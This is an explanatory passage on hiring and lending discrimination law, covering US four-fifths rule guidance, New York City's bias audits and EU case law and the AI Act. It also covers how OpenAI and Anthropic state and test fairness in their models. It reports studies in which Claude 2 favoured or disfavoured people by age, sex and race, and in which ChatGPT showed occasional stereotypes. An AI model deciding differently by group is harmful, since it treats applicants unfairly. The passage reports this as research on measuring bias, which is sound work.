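The EEOC is moving to withdraw the four-fifths rule as federal guidance. On October 16 it sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Employers and courts could still use the calculation, since nothing forbids it.

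Losing the records would matter more than losing the formula, because nobody can compute a group's selection rate without knowing who belongs to the group. A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep data that allow analysis of hiring by race and sex. In November the commission also moved to abolish the yearly workforce reports that large employers have filed for nearly 60 years, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). Yet according to National Law Review, agencies now present group selection rates as evidence of intentional discrimination, so an employer with a large unexplained disparity may face a more serious accusation than before.

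### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to screen job candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

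The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. Checking combinations guards against fairness gerrymandering. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination law. The audit also does not measure whether similar candidates got similar scores.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

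### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes between treatment and effects. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, treats a person less favourably than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The comparison can therefore be with someone treated in the past or with a hypothetical person. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it.

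In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's counterpart to *Manhart*, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. The ruling went further than the American one by covering the open insurance market.

European case law can also treat how long a disparity lasts as evidence of discrimination. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule took effect in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, which would pass the four-fifths rule, and the Court of Justice didn't think the difference was large enough on its face. But the court added that a smaller gap could also be evidence if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. A lender whose acceptance rates for two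 groups differ by a few points in the same direction every year might therefore pass each yearly check and still face a claim based on all the years together.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build and use high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and for scoring people's creditworthiness. Once those duties apply, developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data to find and correct those biases. They must also monitor a system after release and, if it keeps learning, reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. Few laws address this kind of feedback loop, which simulations of lending also describe. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a tolerance, so developers still have to decide what to monitor.

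### What AI developers promise, and how they test it

Developers of general-purpose chatbots also publish their own rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant should treat similar cases consistently, consider relevant context, avoid assumptions based on irrelevant details and follow discrimination law. The rule about similar cases is individual fairness without a metric, since the text doesn't define which cases are similar or which details are irrelevant. The Model Spec doesn't require equal average results across groups, except where a law does.

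It is also hard for a chatbot to be consistent between users just by reasoning about consistency. A model that advises one landlord about a tenant usually can't look up the advice it gave another landlord last week. Only the developer, who can test or record many conversations, can compare them.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is looser. It lists fairness, justice and equality among many values that Claude should weigh against one another, and it bars businesses from using Claude to discriminate illegally against their users. That allows either an individual or a group reading. Anthropic also advises Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to them as a policy. Such a policy treats identical messages alike, but its merit depends on the results across all senders, and the best policy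 overall can still serve some of them badly. Neither company's text sets a period over which to judge fairness.

The companies' published tests are more definite than their rules. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts for 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's age, sex and race, or a name that suggested them. Without special instructions, Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Warning the model in the prompt that discrimination is illegal reduced the differences considerably.

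*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined ordinary conversations. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same requests from users with different names and used another model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the answers. They found such stereotypes in fewer than 1% of cases overall, but more often in open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

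Both tests apply the *Manhart* question of whether the answer would have been different but for the name or the group. They then average over many prompts, which can hide differences that cancel out. If a model favours women by ten percentage points in half of all decisions and men by ten points in the other half, the average difference is zero, although every decision depends on sex.

Single pairs of prompts avoid that, but they are noisy because chatbots answer partly at random. Suppose a model approves a loan 70% of the time under one name and 60% under another. A tester would need about 350 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, but a real applicant sees only one answer.
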